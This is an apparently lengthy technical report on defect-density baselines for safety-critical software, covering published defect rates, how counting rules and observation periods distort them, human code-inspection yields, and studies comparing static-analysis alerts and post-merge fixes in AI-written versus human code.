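Much of this code had already passed the developers' own checks. Amey wrote that all the software examined for the Hercules transport aircraft had been cleared to DO-178B at Level A or B. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels, although Level A demands more testing. Amey said that C code had 100 times as many errors as SPARK code, whereas German's averages imply 6.5 to 42 times as many. German's figures are the better ones to use because Amey worked for Praxis, the British company that sold SPARK tools.

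Praxis also reported some of the lowest traceable defect densities. Its engineers wrote specifications in mathematical notation and checked specifications, designs and code as they went, to remove each error as early as possible. Hall (2007), in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, gives densities of 0.75, 0.22, 0.04, 0.087 and 0 per KLOC for five projects dated between 1992 and 2003. The sample is small, and Hall, who chose the projects, advocates the method. The earliest project appears to be the air-traffic information system that Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton later studied to test the claims made for formal methods. Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, puts the system at 200,000 lines of C, so a density of 0.75 would mean about 150 known defects.

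The figure of 0.04 defects per thousand lines comes from a security system for smart cards. Chapman (2002) explained that 4 defects were found after delivery in 100,000 lines, and Praxis (2006) listed a one-year warranty for the system. Because the count is so small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.10.

The figure of zero probably comes from Tokeneer, an identification system that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency. *NSA Posts Secrets to Writing Secure Code* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2008) reports that three engineers wrote the system's 10,000 lines in 260 person-days and that a later survey found no defects. Even if the survey would have caught every defect, finding none in 10,000 lines is compatible with an underlying density of up to about 0.3 defects per thousand lines.

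The Space Shuttle's flight software is the most famous example of nearly perfect code, but the defect figures usually cited for it are unsuitable as a baseline. *Code Complete* reports 0 defects in 500,000 lines, while the Hofstra slide gives a rate of fewer than 1 error per 10,000 lines, which would allow almost 50 in a program of that size. Neither figure comes with the counts, dates or length of observation an engineer would need to choose between them.

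The table lists the main figures. The method of counting defects differs from row to row, so even rows for the same stage are only roughly comparable.

| Stage of counting | Kind of software | Defects per KLOC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | Course exercises by 810 developers | Mean 120.8; best tenth 28.9 | SEI |
| Before release, entering system test | Large programs | 10–20 (no dataset) | SEI |
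| Before release, in testing | Microsoft applications, about 1992 | 10–20 | *Bugs per lines of code* |
| Before release, in testing | One industrial project | 4.90 | *Algorithm-driven Development* |
| After developers' checks | UK military avionics | C 26–167, Ada 25, SPARK 4 (anomalies) | German |
| After release | 109 published projects | Median 4.3; mean 7.47 | Shah |
| After release | "Industry average" | 1–25 (no dataset) | yegor256 |
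| After release | Organisations by process maturity | 7.5 (lowest) to 1.05 (highest) | SEI, from Jones |
| After release | Microsoft applications, about 1992 | 0.5 | *Bugs per lines of code* |
| After release | 104 projects, by region | Medians 0.02 to 0.40 | eWeek |
| After release | One industrial project | 0.089 | *Algorithm-driven Development* |
| After release | Five Praxis projects | 0 to 0.75 | Hall |
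| Unclear | Space Shuttle flight software | 0, or below 0.1 (no traceable data) | *Bugs per lines of code*; Hofstra University |

### Why the figures differ so much

Counting rules alone can change a density by a factor of ten. Suppose that a pump module's files contain 5,000 lines, half of them comments and blank lines, and that its checkers find 50 defects. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reproduces a breakdown of 1,202 faults in which 14% were serious, 40% moderate and 46% minor. In those proportions, 7 of the module's defects are serious. One company counts every defect and only lines of code:

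50 defects ÷ 2.5 KLOC = 20 per KLOC

Another counts only serious defects and every line in the file:

7 defects ÷ 5 KLOC = 1.4 per KLOC

Both calculations use the same program, and its defect density would change again if the companies disagreed about which mistakes count as defects in the code. In Wagner's breakdown, 36% of the faults were incomplete or wrong specifications or inaccurate documentation.

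Organisations classify defects differently. *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment* (Shull, Feldman and colleagues, 2007) covers records of 1,334 inspections and 6,110 defects from three NASA sources. At one source, 45% of design defects were in a category that included unclear wording and breaches of style standards, while another source had no such category. Logic errors made up 53% of source-code defects at one source and 2% at another. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between projects, but the sources also used different defect categories.

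The length of observation matters because defects keep turning up for years. Shah followed the core of Apache Camel, an open-source program for connecting other programs. Its first release in 2007 had 1 known defect in 17,618 lines, or 0.06 per thousand lines. By August 2012, the total found since the start had reached 5.06 per thousand lines of the code's size at that time. Part of the rise came from defects in new code, but a baseline taken in 2007 would have been about 80 times lower than one taken in 2012.

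In a program that keeps changing, such as Camel, defect density also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. For the July 2012 release, the cumulative rule gives 4.98 defects per KLOC. Dividing the 85 newly found defects by the 5,940 lines added since the preceding release gives 14.31 per KLOC. The same calculation gives 102 per KLOC for a small release that added 49 lines. Shah treats this second measure as unstable because some of the defects were probably in older code.

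*A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019) instead divides the bug reports opened in a year by the program's average size that year. A program of 100,000 lines that receives 200 reports a year would have 2 reports per thousand lines every year by this method, but 10 after five years under the cumulative rule.

How many of a program's defects are counted depends on how much effort goes into finding them and how much the program is used. In 1993 a contractor reviewing the Chinook helicopter's engine-control software found 486 anomalies in the 18% of the code it examined, then stopped. Derek Jones asked whether the reviewers had recorded the time they spent, since the number means little without it. Jones also noted that released software with millions of users may have many reported defects, while a program with no users has none.

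The effect of module size on defect density is less clear. Hatton analysed NASA modules and fitted one curve to the defect counts of modules up to 200 lines long and a steeper curve, rising with the square of the length, to those of longer modules. Rosenberg replied that the apparent fall in density as small modules grow is misleading. Dividing by length can create such a pattern by itself. For example, one defect gives a density of 20 per KLOC in a 50-line module but 2 per KLOC in a 500-line module. Other studies of modules, which Shah summarises, disagree even about whether density rises or falls with size.

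Shah found lower defect densities in larger projects. The median was 5.3 defects per KLOC for projects of up to 400,000 lines and 0.40 for those above 2 million, though only five projects were that large. Shah suggests that teams put more effort into testing large projects.

Comparisons between programming languages also mix the effect of language with other causes. In Shah's review, C projects had a median of 7.9 defects per KLOC and Java projects 3.5. But more than half of the Java projects were open source, against 9% of the C projects, and open-source projects had lower defect densities overall. The C++ projects had a median of 1.3 and a mean of 8.73, so a few projects with very high densities raised the mean. German's comparison of C, Ada and SPARK is more useful to a safety engineer because all the programs ran on military aircraft, although different suppliers wrote them.

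### Building a local baseline

Defect figures depend heavily on how defects are counted, so a company should build its baseline from its own records where it can. It first needs modules that resemble the work it plans to give the agent. They should be in the same language, have a similar function and integrity level, and have been written by people without AI help. In *Software Defect Density Analysis*, López-Martín selected projects from an international database by type of development, platform and generation of language, and each condition leaves fewer projects. A brake supplier that starts with 60 modules might end with six. Those six are more useful than the full 60 if most of the 60 only display menus, but the smaller sample makes the baseline more uncertain.

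Next, the company should write down its counting rules before looking at the totals. It needs to decide whether comments, generated code and reused libraries count towards size, which severities count, and whether three reports of one mistake are one defect or three. It then has to apply the rules to its old records, which may use several sets of categories. Shull and colleagues did this by mapping each NASA source's defect types onto a common list and recording the reason for each mapping. They kept requirements, designs, code and test plans separate, and didn't pool the size and effort data from the three sources because the environments looked too different.

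Defects can also be counted per task or per hour worked. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) deliberately used these measures instead of defects per KLOC to compare 19 developers before and after they began to receive regular feedback on their errors. Defects that reached testing or later fell from 0.42 to 0.34 per task, and from 0.048 to 0.040 per hour. Defects per task would suit a comparison with an AI agent if the agent and the developers receive similar tasks, but defects per hour would not, because an agent's hours aren't comparable to a person's.

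The company should then record when each defect was introduced and when it was found, by date or stage. It can then calculate separate defect densities for code as submitted, after review, after testing and after a fixed period in use. That period should be the same for every module and long enough for customers to start using the software. DevelopSense describes a company that counted escaped defects for six months after each release. Its customers typically took 18 months to two years to install the new version everywhere, so most of the bug reports arrived after the company had stopped counting.

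The result should include a spread, because defects cluster. O'Reilly's *Typical Errors*, an extract from *Code Complete*, recounts that IBM identified 31 of the 425 classes (units of code) in one of its database systems as error-prone. Suppose that the brake supplier's six modules total 20,000 lines and 40 defects, with these densities per KLOC:

1.0, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0, 2.0, 9.0

The overall density is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0 defects per KLOC. The mean of the six modules' densities is higher, at 2.85, because the worst module is short but counts as much as the others. The median is 1.8. An agent whose code had 2.5 defects per KLOC would do better than the mean but worse than the overall density and the median, so the company has to choose its measure before it sees the agent's result. It should also find out why the worst module has such a high density. If that module handles the hardest calculations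 and the agent's task is similar, 9.0 may be the more relevant baseline.

If the 40 defects had arisen independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the overall density would be about 1.4 to 2.7. The module with a density of 9.0 suggests that the rate isn't constant, so the real uncertainty is greater. Recalculating the density many times from random selections of whole modules gives a more realistic range, though with only six modules that range is still rough.

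### Signs that a baseline is wrong

A low density after little testing is the most common warning sign. Suppose testers spend 50 hours on a 5,000-line module and find 10 defects, then spend 5 hours on another of the same length and find 2. The second module has a density of 0.4 defects per KLOC against 2.0 for the first, but the testers were finding defects in it twice as fast, one every 2.5 hours instead of every 5. They probably stopped with many defects still to find. Readers can spot this if the hours of review and testing are recorded beside each density.

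Defect density may fall steadily towards the most recent releases only because users have had less time to find defects in them. A sudden drop in the month when the company changed its bug tracker or its definition of "serious" probably reflects the change in recording. A category with no entries is also worth checking. One of the NASA sources recorded no data-handling errors, and Shull and colleagues suspected that its inspectors had filed them under "other".

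The most direct way to check a baseline is to search some of the old code again. If 10,000 lines of released code have 5 recorded defects, the baseline is 0.5 defects per thousand lines. If new reviewers then find 15 more defects that were already in that release, the true density was at least 2.0. Holding an agent to the original figure would therefore set a standard at least four times as strict as the one the human developers met.

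## How many defects human inspection finds

A company needs to know how many defects its reviewers catch as well as how many its programmers introduce. Published figures for the share of defects people find when checking other people's work range from under 10% to over 90%. The main figures are at least twenty years old, and many come from formal inspections, which are slower and more thorough than the review most code gets today.

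### Fagan's inspection

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes the standard inspection method, which comes from IBM. The team usually has four members: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who runs the inspection and preferably comes from another project. A code inspection goes as follows.

1. Planning. The moderator checks that the code has compiled without errors, chooses the team and schedules the sessions.
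2. Preparation. Each member studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, with a checklist and a ranking of the kinds of defect that recent inspections found most often.
3. Meeting. One member paraphrases the code aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch. The others speak up when they see a defect, and the moderator records its type and severity, but nobody tries to solve it there. The team covers about 150 lines an hour and stops after two hours, because people then start to miss more.
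4. Rework. The author fixes every recorded defect.
5. Follow-up. The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

At these rates, each member would need 40 hours to prepare for a 5,000-line pump module and 33 hours to go through it in meetings. For four people, that comes to nearly 300 hours, not including the time to fix defects.

The first of Fagan's two main sets of results came from part of a large IBM operating system, which three programmers designed and 13 coded. The team inspected all of the design and code. Coding productivity was 23% higher than in work done without inspections, because fixing defects early took less time. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer defects per thousand lines than code reviewed in walkthroughs, which are less formal meetings led by the code's author.

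That 38% shows that inspections found more defects than walkthroughs did, but it is not a detection yield, which is the share of existing defects that a review finds. If both samples began with the same defect density, inspections caught about 63% of the defects if walkthroughs caught 40%, but only about 44% if walkthroughs caught 10%.

The second set does give a yield. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in COBOL, a business language. Inspections found 38 defects per thousand statements, or 82% of the 46 per thousand found by the end of six months' use. Testing before acceptance found the rest. This was one small program, and the 82% covers inspections of both the design and the code, so a company that inspects only the code should expect a lower yield.

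### Pull requests and other lighter reviews

Today most teams review code through pull requests. One or two colleagues read the changed lines when they have time, leave comments and approve the change once the author has dealt with them. Usually nobody moderates the review, sets a reading speed or records how long the reading took.

The formal version is much closer to Fagan's. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* tells the moderator to postpone the meeting if the inspectors haven't prepared enough. The author must correct every major defect, and the moderator verifies the corrections. An approved pull request doesn't guarantee this level of care, since the reviewer may have studied every line or glanced at a few.

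The formal process also takes calendar time. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, estimated that about 1,500 inspections lengthened one release of AT&T's telephone-switch software from 60 weeks to 70. They also described an early system, similar to the pull request, in which reviewers read the code privately and then posted comments online for the others to build on.

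The closest older measurement of lighter review comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, compared team inspections of code with audits by a single reviewer. The inspections found about three times as many defects per page. All of the audited code was new, whereas much of the inspected code was reused and had probably already been cleared of some defects, so inspection's real advantage may have been larger. A single pull-request reviewer works much as JPL's auditors did. A company should therefore measure how many defects its own pull-request reviews find before it assumes that they catch as many as inspections.

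### Published yields

Wagner's 2006 survey of published studies reports that inspections found between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. Both averages are too low to serve as a baseline for teams inspecting code. They are based on about 38 values, and 16 of those come from a single experiment, which reported a figure for each of four reading methods in each of four bands of reading time. A figure for less than two hours' reading therefore counts as much as one for the whole Space Shuttle project. The 16 values average about 15%, while the other 22 average about 47%, with a median of 42%.

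Wagner also pooled code with requirements and design documents, and individuals with teams. If three reviewers each find 30% of the defects, independently of the others, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and find 66%. The same reviewers would therefore score 30% in a study of individuals and 66% in a study of teams.

The highest value in the survey is for the Space Shuttle's software. Inspections before the build, the step that assembles the pieces into a complete program, found 85.4% of the defects, and other inspections found a further 7.3%, for a total of 92.7%. Wagner repeats these percentages from an earlier publication and gives no counts. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reports that an independent contractor also checked the flight control software, which made defects that inspectors missed more likely to be found. The yield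 is therefore probably less inflated than most, but few companies can afford the same care.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) treated code inspections separately from design inspections in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*. From published data, they took 19% as the lowest share of defects that code inspection finds, 57% as the most likely and 70% as the highest. The 19% comes from a Hewlett-Packard project and covers only defects that testing could also have found. Briand and colleagues fitted a triangular distribution to the three values, and its mean is (19 + 57 + 70) ÷ 3 = 49%.

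That is close to Wagner's average of 47% when the reading-time experiment is excluded, but the two surveys share some sources, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Both figures may also be too high because, as Briand and colleagues acknowledge, companies whose inspections went badly are less likely to publish the results. For a team that inspects code carefully, a yield of about half is a reasonable first assumption, though anything from 20% to 70% is possible.

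The benchmark that Briand and colleagues built from these data scores the cost that inspections save, as a share of the cost of finding and fixing the same defects by testing alone:

share of cost saved = yield × (1 − hours per defect in inspection ÷ hours per defect in testing)

If testing takes 6 hours per defect, a team that finds 40% of the defects by inspection at 0.67 hours each saves 36% of the time that testing alone would take. A team that finds 57% at 2.7 hours each saves 31%. The first team saves more time but leaves 60% of the defects for testing to find, compared with 43% for the second. A maker of infusion pumps should therefore use the share of defects found as its baseline, rather than the time saved.

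JPL's data cover 203 inspections between 1987 and 1990. They don't show what share of the defects inspectors found, because the laboratory counted the defects found per page but didn't count those that turned up later. On average, five people spent a total of 28 hours inspecting 35 pages and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. Only 34 of the inspections covered code. Kelly and colleagues excluded 11 reports of inspections that broke basic rules, so the data reflect inspections by teams that followed the method.

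The table sets the main yields side by side, including two student experiments that bear on team size and on planted defects.

| Material | Reviewers | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna program, design and code | Teams of three to five | 82% | Fagan |
| Space Shuttle software, before the build | Project inspectors | 85.4% | Wagner |
| Code from published projects | Mostly company teams | 19% to 70%, most likely 57% | Briand and colleagues |
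| One program in an experiment | Experienced professionals | 38% | Briand and colleagues |
| C program with 45 planted defects | 14 graduate students | 67% | Porter and colleagues |
| Requirements document with 99 planted defects | One team of three students | 35% on average | Porter and colleagues |
| The same document | Nine such teams combined | 78% | Porter and colleagues |

### What raises or lowers the yield

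Some of the clearest evidence is that inspection teams find more defects when they read more slowly. Buck's IBM study, summarised in a 1995 review by Porter and colleagues, collected data from 106 inspections of the same piece of COBOL code. Every team faced the same defects, so a team that found more had found a larger share of them. Teams that covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more than faster teams, and extra preparation also helped. Similarly, inspections at JPL found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages.

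The right speed depends on the code. Aetna's teams covered 539 statements an hour in their code meetings and still found 82% of the defects. Fagan noted that teams inspected this kind of business program four to six times as fast as operating-system code. Braking software, with its timing constraints and direct control of hardware, is probably closer to operating-system code.

The meeting may matter less than Fagan thought. He expected reviewers to understand the code through preparation and find most of the defects at the meeting, but in 13 design inspections at AT&T, only about 5% of the defects first came up at the meeting. In an experiment with 21 graduate students, those who reread the document alone found more defects in total than those who met. If this holds for professionals reading code, pull-request review loses little by having no meeting, provided reviewers spend that time reading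 instead.

The number of defects found also depends on what reviewers look for. In an experiment by Porter and colleagues, 48 graduate students inspected requirements documents in teams of three. Some used a checklist, some had no particular method, and others followed scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of defect. Each member of a scenario team had a different scenario. The scenario teams found the most defects, and the checklist teams did no better than those with no method.

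Another study in the same review suggests that training helps too. One of three groups of professional developers received a day and a half of training in reading and understanding programs. Customers then reported 90% fewer defects to that group, while the number reported to the other two groups did not change. Because only one group was trained, some other change in its work could have contributed to the drop.

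The share of defects that inspection finds also varies with the kind of defect. In one study that Wagner cites, code readers found 71% of defects in computation and 65% in initialisation, but only 47% in interfaces between parts of the program, 43% in control flow and 21% in data handling. A reviewer would therefore be much more likely to notice a wrong formula for the pump's motor speed than a misused data structure.

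The same reviewers can therefore have different yields on code with different mixes of defects. If half of a module's defects are in computation and half in data handling, these readers would find 46% of them. If one-fifth are in computation and four-fifths in data handling, they would find 31%. AI-written code can contain a different mix from human code, so a yield measured on human code may not apply to it.

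Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they missed defects independently. In the experiment with 99 planted defects, the average team of three found 35%. If the nine teams' results had been independent, together they would have missed about 2% of the defects (0.65⁹). They actually missed 22%. No defect was obvious enough for every team to find. Adding reviewers of the same kind does little to catch the defects that were too hard for any team to find.

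### How much the process matters

The most careful test of the inspection process is *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), which followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, on a project to build a compiler for telephone-switch software. For each piece of code, typically about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect it and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, they also varied whether the author fixed the defects found by the first team before the second team began. They drew the reviewers at random, mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

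None of these choices significantly changed the number of defects found per thousand lines. But the researchers had stopped assigning single reviewers after seven inspections, because those inspections found the fewest defects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two reviewers do as well as four, but not that one is enough. The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, compared with nearly 60 at Fagan's rates for four people.

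The experiment also shows why a company shouldn't count every review comment as a defect. Only 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change. Counting every issue would have overstated the number of defects found more than fivefold.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) analysed the same inspections again in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* to find what explained the differences. The size and function of the code accounted for 13 times as much of the variation in defects found as team size, number of sessions and repairs combined. The presence of two particular reviewers out of the 11 accounted for almost nine times as much as those three factors. They concluded that companies would gain more from better ways of reading code than from rearranging the inspection process.

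The result for code is limited evidence about yield because the researchers counted the defects found, not the share found. A larger or more difficult piece of code may simply have had more defects to find. The result for reviewers is better evidence because reviewers were assigned at random. However, the statistical procedure selected the two reviewers with the strongest effects, which tends to exaggerate those effects, and all the data come from one project. A company setting a baseline should therefore measure the yield of several reviewers, since its best reviewer's yield is a poor guide to what the others would catch.

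The 1995 review by Porter and colleagues had already argued that authors often overstated the benefits of inspection. Some assumed that every defect found in an inspection would otherwise have reached customers, although testing would have caught many of them. Others overestimated the effort needed to find the defects later. At Hewlett-Packard, inspections of one system took 90 hours and found 12 critical and 78 lesser defects. The company estimated a net saving of 618 hours, assuming that each critical defect would have taken 20 hours to find by testing. Finding and fixing a defect through unit and module testing on the same project had taken about six hours. At six hours per defect, the net saving falls to 450 hours.

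These objections are mainly about money, and inspections still saved time in the corrected example. But the first objection also matters for safety, because inspection improves the released product only when it catches defects that later checks would miss.

### Estimating a yield when the total is unknown

Fagan estimated the total number of defects by waiting to see what later testing and use revealed, which takes months. Two other methods give an estimate right after the review.

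One way to estimate how many defects reviewers miss is seeding, in which someone plants known defects before the review starts. In an experiment with 14 graduate students, the reviewers found 30 of the 45 planted defects, or two-thirds. They also raised about 26 other issues that appeared to affect how the program ran. If they also found two-thirds of the natural defects, meaning those that nobody planted, the program had about 39 of them (26 ÷ 2/3) and about 13 remained. If the planted defects were easier to find than the natural ones, the reviewers found less than two-thirds of the natural defects and more than 13 remained.

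The second method is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals. It uses the overlap between two reviewers who work separately. Suppose that reviewer A finds 20 defects in the pump module, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B has found 10 of A's 20, or half. If B also found half of all the defects in the module, then B's 15 are half of the total, which must be 30:

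estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects. Their combined yield is about 83%, and about 5 defects remain.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers find defects independently, so that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. If they talk to each other during the review, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. The estimate is too high if they look for different things, such as A checking only the arithmetic and B only the timing, because the overlap shrinks. At Lucent, reviewers often found no defects in common, so the calculation would have divided by zero, and Porter and colleagues decided not to use the method. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. With an overlap of 8 instead of 10, the estimate for the pump module would be 37 or 38 defects.

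Independence can fail even when the reviewers never speak, because some defects are easier to see than others. Suppose the module has 50 defects. Each reviewer finds 70% of the 20 obvious ones and 10% of the 30 subtle ones, so each finds 17. About 10 are the same, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives 17 × 17 ÷ 10, or about 29 defects. The reviewers have found 24 different defects and appear to have a yield of 83%, but their true yield is 48%. The nine student teams' results suggest that defects differ widely in how hard they are to find. When two similar reviewers read the same code for the same purpose, the company should therefore treat the estimated total as a minimum.

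## How many defects AI-written code contains, compared with human code

Studies that compare AI-written and human code disagree about which contains more defects. Some found that checking tools raised fewer warnings on AI code, while others found that AI code needed repair more often after release. Excluding some older models, most of the gaps are smaller than a factor of two. The human projects in Shah's review varied far more, from 0.05 to nearly 50 defects per KLOC, so the choice of human baseline can matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

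### Alerts on functions written from the same description

The largest comparison of AI and human code counts static-analysis alerts, which are warnings from tools that read code without running it and may or may not point to real defects. Improta and colleagues took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 GitHub projects. They gave three AI models each function's signature (its name, inputs and type of output) and the comment describing it, and asked them to write the function.

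The models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java and its gpt-oss-20B for C, plus DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. All date from 2025 or earlier. They wrote each function in one attempt, without compiling or testing it. For each language, the researchers ran the same checking tool on every version, leaving out rules about style and documentation.

The last two columns of the results table are approximate because they come from dividing the total alerts by the number of functions and then by the functions' average length.

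| Language | Author | Lines per function | Alerts per function | Alerts per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Human | 26.4 | 0.80 | 30 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 0.68 | 47 |
| C | Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 0.85 | 68 |
| C | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 0.99 | 141 |
| Java | Human | 14.1 | 0.91 | 65 |
| Java | gpt-3.5-turbo | 9.0 | 0.73 | 81 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 0.56 | 81 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 1.09 | 144 |
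| Python | Human | 12.8 | 1.50 | 118 |
| Python | gpt-3.5-turbo | 6.8 | 0.65 | 95 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.2 | 2.02 | 279 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 1.12 | 198 |

The models differ from one another at least as much as they differ from people. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code triggered nearly twice as many alerts per function as Qwen2.5-Coder's, and human code fell in between. A separate tool that looks only for security weaknesses flagged 3.0% of human-written Java functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of AI-written ones. In C, it flagged 8.9% of human-written functions and 6.7% to 9.4% of AI-written ones.

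A single rule can change whether human or AI code has the lower alert density. Human Python code had 118 alerts per thousand lines of code, compared with 95 for gpt-3.5-turbo. But 202,259 of the 429,247 alerts on the human code came from a rule against using parts of an object that programmers conventionally treat as private. Improta and colleagues note that experienced developers often break this convention on purpose. Without that rule, the human figure falls to about 62, below the gpt-3.5-turbo figure of about 92.

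CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, reported in late 2025 that AI-written pull requests had 1.7 times as many issues as human ones. This figure also calls for caution, because it counts issues that CodeRabbit's own product raised, including readability issues, rather than confirmed defects. In the Lucent inspections, only 18% of the issues that human reviewers recorded were true defects.

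Improta and colleagues also compared code at different stages of development. The human functions came from published projects, where other people had probably read, run and corrected many of them, while the AI functions were first attempts. This puts the AI at a disadvantage that a coding agent would partly avoid, because it can compile and test its work before submitting it.

### The line-count problem

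In four rows of the table, the AI-written code has fewer alerts per function than the human code but more per thousand lines of code (KLOC), because the AI functions are much shorter. These rows are gpt-oss-20B in C, gpt-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder in Java, and DeepSeek-Coder in Python.

Suppose that a person and an AI each leave an average of 0.2 defects in a function. The person's version has 20 lines and the AI's has 10:

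0.2 defects ÷ 0.020 KLOC = 10 per KLOC

0.2 defects ÷ 0.010 KLOC = 20 per KLOC

The AI's defect density is twice the person's, but a device that needs 100 of these functions will contain about 20 defects whether the AI or the person writes them. The AI could match the person's density by halving the number of defects in each function. It could also do so by spreading the same code over twice as many lines, but that would not make the device safer.

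In the C results, for example, one rule raises an alert when two neighbouring inputs to a function have the same type, because a programmer who calls the function might swap them by accident. This rule accounts for about a third of the alerts on human C code, or somewhat more. The researchers gave the models the human function's signature, so the alert usually appears whatever code the model writes. In a function with half as many lines, the same alert adds twice as much to the number of alerts per line.

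Counting defects per function also has a weakness, since a short function may simply be incomplete. Improta and colleagues think the models probably left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They did not test whether any function did what its description required. If an AI version of a pump function omits the check on the maximum dose, it has a serious defect that may trigger no alert. DeepSeek-Coder returned no code for 19,071 of the Java tasks (8.6%), and a tool can find few defects in an empty function.

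Comparing defects per function is fair only if both versions do everything required. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the human and the AI the same requirements and count each missing requirement as a defect.

### A newer model on harder tasks

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks, 200 in each language. They chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had each triggered three or more alerts, including some of the same type. Because these tasks were selected as issue-prone, the results do not show how often the model goes wrong in ordinary work. People also did worse on these tasks, with 72.0% of their C functions triggering an alert, compared with 46% in the full collection.

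Opus 4.8's functions triggered 933 alerts, and the human-written functions triggered 947. But the tool raised security alerts on 30.2% of the model's functions, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The most severe security alerts were about equally common for the model and humans in Java and C, but in Python they appeared on 15 of the model's 200 functions and 3 of the human ones.

The selection of tasks probably made the comparison harder for the AI. The researchers picked tasks on which AI models had triggered alerts, whether or not the human version had. A new model with similar tendencies would do badly on such tasks, and Opus 4.8 triggered the type of alert a task was selected for on 62.8% of them. Opus 4.8 still roughly matched people on ordinary alerts, which is a fairly good result, although the researchers again ran none of the code.

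The newer model, Opus 4.8, wrote functions 99% as long as the human ones in Python and 95% as long in Java, so it makes little difference in those languages whether alerts are counted per line or per function. The choice matters more in C, where its functions were 79% as long. Its C code triggered 4% fewer alerts than human code per function but about 23% more per line.

### AI code that developers kept

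A company wants to know about defects in the code its engineers have accepted, not only in first attempts. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI code that developers had added to their projects by the end of 2025. They found this code by searching for developers' comments that credited an AI tool, most often ChatGPT. They checked 100 of the functions by hand and confirmed that 87 were described as AI-generated.

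The researchers matched each piece of AI code with up to two pieces of human code from the same project, in the same language and, where possible, within 20% of its length. The human code came from before the project's first known use of AI, so it is less likely to have been written with AI help. Matching by length removes most of the line-count problem. But the matched pieces do different jobs, whereas Improta and colleagues compared functions meant to do the same thing.

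The AI code triggered 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of code, 26% fewer than the 13.56 for human code. Nearly all of the difference came from less serious alerts. The rates of high-risk alerts, which matter most to a brake supplier, were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code, or about one in every 1,900 lines. About half of the human alerts and 45% of the AI ones concerned unused or ineffective code.

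The results also depended on the programming language. AI code had a higher density of both total and high-risk alerts than human code in C, but a lower density of both in C++. Manufacturers use both languages for embedded software, so an average across languages could mislead them.

Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after developers added it. Over the first week, AI-assisted changes needed little more attention than human ones. Over 30 and 90 days, developers went back to them more often, rewrote more lines and were slightly more likely to make a change labelled as a fix. This happened even though the AI-assisted changes were smaller to begin with and had fewer alerts. Some of the later work may have been unrelated to defects, since developers also return to code to extend it.

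The study's main weakness is that developers decided which AI code went into the sample. They chose when to ask for help, what to keep and whether to credit the AI in a comment. Those who credit the AI may also be more careful than those who don't. The study covers only AI code that developers kept and credited, so it doesn't show how much bad code they threw away.

### Repairs after merging

A later repair is better evidence of a defect than an alert, because it means somebody found a problem worth fixing. Two studies looked for repairs to merged pull requests and reached opposite results, although both used AIDev, a public collection of coding agents' pull requests, and covered the same five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

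Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that merged within 30 days, was labeled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. They found such a candidate fix for 20.9% of the AI agents' pull requests and 14.7% of people's.

Many of these candidate fixes repaired something else in the same file, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each one corrected the specific change. A person rechecked samples of these judgements and found that 27 of the 30 fixes the model had identified in each group were genuine. This step left 74 fixes for 2,012 agent pull requests and 95 for 4,063 human ones, which gives the rates of 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people.

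That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Agents' odds were an estimated 1.62 times the human odds, but this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

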